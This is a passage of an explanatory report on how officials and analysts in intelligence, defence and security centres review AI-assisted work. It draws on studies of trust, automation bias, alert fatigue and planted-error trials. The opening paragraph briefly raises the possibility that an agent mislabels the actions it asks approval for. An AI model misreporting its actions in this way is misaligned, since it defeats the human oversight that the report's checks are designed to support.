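If the agent works on forty files a day and asks for permission eight times per file, the official faces 320 prompts. Replacing these with one review of changes and one payment decision per file, plus approval of ten letters to employers, leaves 90 decisions. That is still a lot, and the forty payment decisions matter most. An automated check should cover the other actions too, since an agent may mislabel what it is doing. The office should place its seeded errors mainly among the payments. If officials approve a wrong payment as readily on their fortieth file as the testers approved dangerous commands, the office needs to give them fewer files, because it cannot make the prompt any clearer.

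## Reviewing AI-assisted analysis in intelligence, defence and cyber security

The benefits official can check an AI's output against a payslip, but a minister who hears an intelligence briefing usually has no source document to check. An analyst has read the reports, some of them too secret to pass on, and gives the minister a judgement in a few sentences. If AI helped to produce that judgement, the minister relies on the analyst to have checked it. The analyst often has only hours to do this and few colleagues who are allowed to see the same material.

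### From raw reports to a briefing

In an invented case, a minister wants to know by six o'clock whether a neighbouring state is about to move missiles to the border. The analyst has four hours and 300 reports. An AI system translates them all, selects 20 and summarises those. One detail might change like this on its way to the minister:

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw report | "Trucks at the base, perhaps carrying fuel" | The source's reasons for thinking so |
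| AI translation | "Fuel trucks at the base" | The word "perhaps" |
| AI summary | "Several reports of fuel trucks" | The fact that they all repeat one source |
| Analyst's draft | "A move is likely; moderate confidence" | Which reports the analyst opened |
| Senior review | "A move is likely" | The confidence rating |
| Spoken briefing | "They're getting ready to move" | The likelihood |

The analyst could catch the AI's errors by opening the original reports and comparing their sources. Once the draft is written, probably nobody has both the time and the documents to do so. The reviewer may also assume that the analyst checked the summary while the analyst counts on the reviewer to spot mistakes, so neither takes responsibility for checking it. One of the 280 reports that the AI left out might mention that the move is off, and a reader could not tell from the summary.

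Some warnings are never written down. Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, interviewed analysts and found that information travels informally as well as formally, often through professional networks. If a colleague phones an analyst to say that a source exaggerates, the reviewer may never hear of it.

The draft could link each main claim to the original reports and record whether a person opened them. At five minutes per report, the analyst would need 100 minutes to read the 20 selected reports and 25 hours to read all 300. It therefore makes sense to start with the reports the conclusion depends on, then sample a few that the AI rejected.

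### What senior officials want to know

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how analysts should convey AI's uncertainty to senior officials. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the Alan Turing Institute study. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictitious output from an AI classifier in a scenario about election security.

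The officials examined the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other sources. They wanted it backed up by evidence from sources they could understand. They were more confident in AI's ability to identify an event than to explain its cause, and they would use its output to start an investigation but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. A minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model. Officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

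The officials were reacting to an imaginary system while researchers watched, which may have made them more cautious. The findings also date from January 2024 or earlier, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. The exercise did not test whether extra information led to better decisions.

The report's recommendations go beyond its evidence. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to accuracy and consistency over time, then combine these into a single confidence rating. That rating would inform the standard terms for likelihood and confidence that British analysts already use. Officials would receive a plain assessment, with a technical annex on request and a short expert briefing before important decisions. The analysts' organisation would remain responsible for judging the model's limitations.

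A single rating is easy to read but can hide differences in a model's accuracy between kinds of case. Suppose one model is right 80 per cent of the time in every region. Another is right 95 per cent of the time in a well-documented region, which accounts for two thirds of its work, and 50 per cent of the time in a poorly documented one, which accounts for the rest. Both have an overall accuracy of 80 per cent, but the second does no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the poorly documented region. The analyst should therefore base the rating on cases like the one in question, and tell the official if there are too few of them.

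### How analysts gain and lose trust in AI

*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) analysed 30 incidents in which US intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. Supradyadic trust depends on other people as well as on the user and the AI. Dorton found 27 influences from other people. Ten concerned whether users or other experts had helped develop the system, and seven concerned the people who supplied or labelled its data.

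One participant described analysts who labelled training data but could not rate their confidence or answer "I don't know", so their uncertainty was lost before the AI produced anything. Another participant's team needed a month or longer to work out an answer, by which time others had "latched on to the AI output". The team then had to ask those people to tell their bosses that they were wrong. A third said that specialists who relied on the AI were no longer "able to pick out errors".

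Checking could also be too much work. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a guide from a US research organisation, quotes an analyst from the same research who spent "hours per day combing through reports" after an incident with an AI and then used it less. Part of the problem was how hard it was to find anything, but a manager who saw only the fall in use might conclude that the analyst distrusted the AI's answers.

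These incidents are useful for finding weak points in a procedure. They cannot show how common each problem is, because participants chose memorable events. They also cannot show whether the participants' trust was justified.

Some people in the profession argue that generative AI is turning analysts from authors into judges of machine-written text. They fear that fluent writing will carry too much weight and that junior analysts will have fewer of the discussions with mentors that teach them to reason. This is informed opinion and fits the remark about specialists who miss errors, but it is not a measurement of any change in analysts' judgement. An agency could investigate by having some junior analysts write first drafts without AI for six months while others use it, then comparing how well the two groups find faults in the same assessment.

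### Cadets and the aircraft test

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

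| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between people | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may help, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and someone who recognises an aircraft has less reason to accept a wrong answer. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Timing may also have contributed, because the public took part in 2022 and the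 cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

The last row of the table is hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets resist good advice as much as the public does. They describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 519 easier rounds would have included advice. The analysis covers 516. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as rejecting good advice.

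Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but in this experiment the label did not indicate whether the advice was right. The experiment left out cases in which an AI gives no warning, such as when it fails to notice an aircraft.

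### Four image analysts in Brazil

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) are developing an AI assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that works offline. It would help analysts identify radars and other electronic equipment in aerial images by finding the relevant passages in a technical manual. As a first step, four analysts wrote a report on one image without AI and rated their workload from 1 to 7 on the NASA-TLX scales. Mental demand averaged 6.0, effort 5.0 and the overall score 4.2.

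Those scores do not show whether AI reduces workload, because nobody has yet done the task with the assistant. They are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall score runs from about 2.5 to 5.9, so the typical workload could be fairly light or very heavy. A pilot this small can still show that the questionnaire is practical and that searching and comparing deserve attention. If the same four analysts later try the assistant, and the changes in their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, the average would have to fall by about 1.8 points for the drop to be statistically significant. Few people have the training for this work, so asking each analyst to write several reports with and without AI would be more realistic than recruiting a large sample.

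The study also compared the AI with the analysts on a ten-question test about the manual. Dantas and colleagues write that the AI "matches the human score" of 8, but three of the four analysts scored 10. The AI took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When the AI also gave the reasons an analyst would need to check, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst took.

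### Why security analysts ignore alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at one such centre, which protects a US supercomputing facility. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were linked to successful attacks. At least 27 per cent came from failed attacks, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", meaning that the software correctly detected something the organisation had a good reason to allow.

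At one minute per alert, even 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours, while nine people working eight-hour days have 72 hours a day between them. Analysts in a study reported in *SherAgent* (2026) needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate each high-severity alert. Software therefore has to filter or handle most of the alerts. The supercomputing centre began to block some suspicious connections automatically in 2020.

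Published rates of false alarms depend on what counts as false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from Vectra AI, a security company that sells products for this problem. The company reports an average of 4,484 alerts a day, of which 83 per cent are false and 67 per cent are beyond what staff can deal with. Practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers. Better detection would not remove these alerts, because the software has already detected the event correctly and lacks only the organisation's reason for allowing it.

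Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains. Suppose 100 of a million events are malicious, and the detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. It produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real.

Ignoring some alerts is rational. If one alert in 10,000 of a certain type reveals an attack and each takes ten minutes to check, finding an attack takes nearly 1,700 hours on average. If one in 50 of another type reveals an attack, finding one takes just over eight hours. An analyst should start with the second type unless the first reveals attacks at least 200 times as harmful.

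The centre may keep ignoring a type of alert after its reason for doing so no longer applies. An update may change what the alert means, or an attacker may learn which alerts nobody reads. The centre should record why it ignores each type, set a date to reconsider and check a random sample in the meantime. It also needs other ways to find attacks, since the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined.

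### Language models in a working security centre

The longest study of analysts using a language model in a live security centre followed 45 people for ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that they sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, of which 31 per cent asked what a computer command meant and 22 per cent concerned writing or editing text. One-off exchanges made up 41 per cent, and only some of the analysts kept using GPT-4. According to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), they used it to make sense of what they were seeing, not as an authority on what to decide.

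This suggests that analysts can use a language model in their work and still reach the verdict themselves. However, a wrong explanation of a command can still lead to a wrong verdict, and the queries alone do not show whether analysts noticed such mistakes. The study also covered only one organisation and an old model. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports how researchers who worked as analysts in a security centre built an AI agent and observed their colleagues using it. It also describes earlier research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

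Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people with experience of both security centres and language models. The interviewees feared that colleagues would rely on the models too much, and blamed this risk more on human factors and unprepared organisations than on the technology. They were still willing to adopt the models, and said they had little choice because of competition.

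### When the AI calls a harmful email harmless

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, is the closest test of whether security analysts catch AI errors. Each of 167 analysts reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasons given by Microsoft's AI agent, including one planted error of each kind. Another group worked without AI.

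| The agent's error | Accepted by analysts with the agent | Same mistake by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Called a harmful email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Called a harmless email harmful | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "harmful" verdicts. But they accepted its "harmless" verdicts much more readily. This came mostly from a shift in bias, since their sensitivity was similar with the agent (a *d′* of 1.18) and without it (1.34). Analysts without AI missed fewer harmful emails largely because they flagged more emails overall, including 35 per cent of the harmless ones.

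Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. The trial's own rates show what that would give up. Suppose the agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and is wrong about 50, the error rate that participants were told to expect:

| Who reviews the 1,000 emails | Harmful emails missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 |
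| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts without AI | 8 or 9 | About 330 |

Reviewing the agent's verdicts would catch 27 harmful emails in about 30 hours. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but the figures only make sense as minutes.) That could be worthwhile if one successful attack takes weeks to repair. With a more accurate agent, the same 30 hours of reviewing would catch fewer. Each analyst saw only two planted errors, in a paid online session, so a centre should measure its own rates before it stops reviewing.

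### Estimating a submariner's workload from the vessel

Conklin and colleagues propose that software should also consider how busy the analyst is. Their example is a sailor who operates a submarine's combat system and, in their concept, also watches for cyber attacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. Asking this sailor to fill in a questionnaire during an emergency is out of the question, and body sensors are impractical on watch. The software would instead estimate workload from data the submarine already records:

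- **Depth:** high workload near the surface, low when deep.
- **Nearby vessels and other contacts:** high above 15, medium from 5 to 15.
- **Manoeuvres:** high after three or more in an hour.
- **Emergencies:** always high, for example when a torpedo is in the water.

A separate estimate of the submarine's exposure to cyber attack would depend mainly on whether the submarine is communicating with the outside. The software would hold back minor alerts when the crew is evading a torpedo and the submarine has no outside connection. It would show more alerts during a routine communications session, when the sailor has time and an attack is more likely. It would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and sometimes require a human review to prevent complacency.

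Nobody has tested whether such data predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues call this central claim a hypothesis, and their thresholds still need calibration. They also assume that a sailor has plenty of capacity on a quiet, deep voyage, but long uneventful watches can make people miss rare events. A simulator study could plant the same attacks in busy, moderate and quiet watches. If sailors miss more attacks in the busy and quiet watches than in the moderate ones, the software needs to detect boredom as well as overload.

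### The missing test of required checkpoints

No published study seems to have planted AI errors at a checkpoint that analysts must complete in their real work and counted how many they caught. Agencies may have run such tests and kept the results secret. Research on AI for open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available information, has a similar gap. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that only one had measured how often a complete system invents information. The rate was 4 per cent under favourable conditions. Few of the studies examined verification, reporting or decision support, the stages at which an error reaches someone who can act on it.

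An agency could run the test as an exercise, using old reports and planting three kinds of error in the AI's work: a translation that drops a "perhaps", a summary that counts one source three times, and a selection that leaves out the report contradicting the rest. If twelve analysts each reviewed work containing five errors, there would be 60 chances to catch one, enough to tell a catch rate of 50 per cent from one of 80 per cent. The agency should follow each missed error through senior review to the spoken briefing, then ask the official who heard it how likely the event is and what that judgement is based on.
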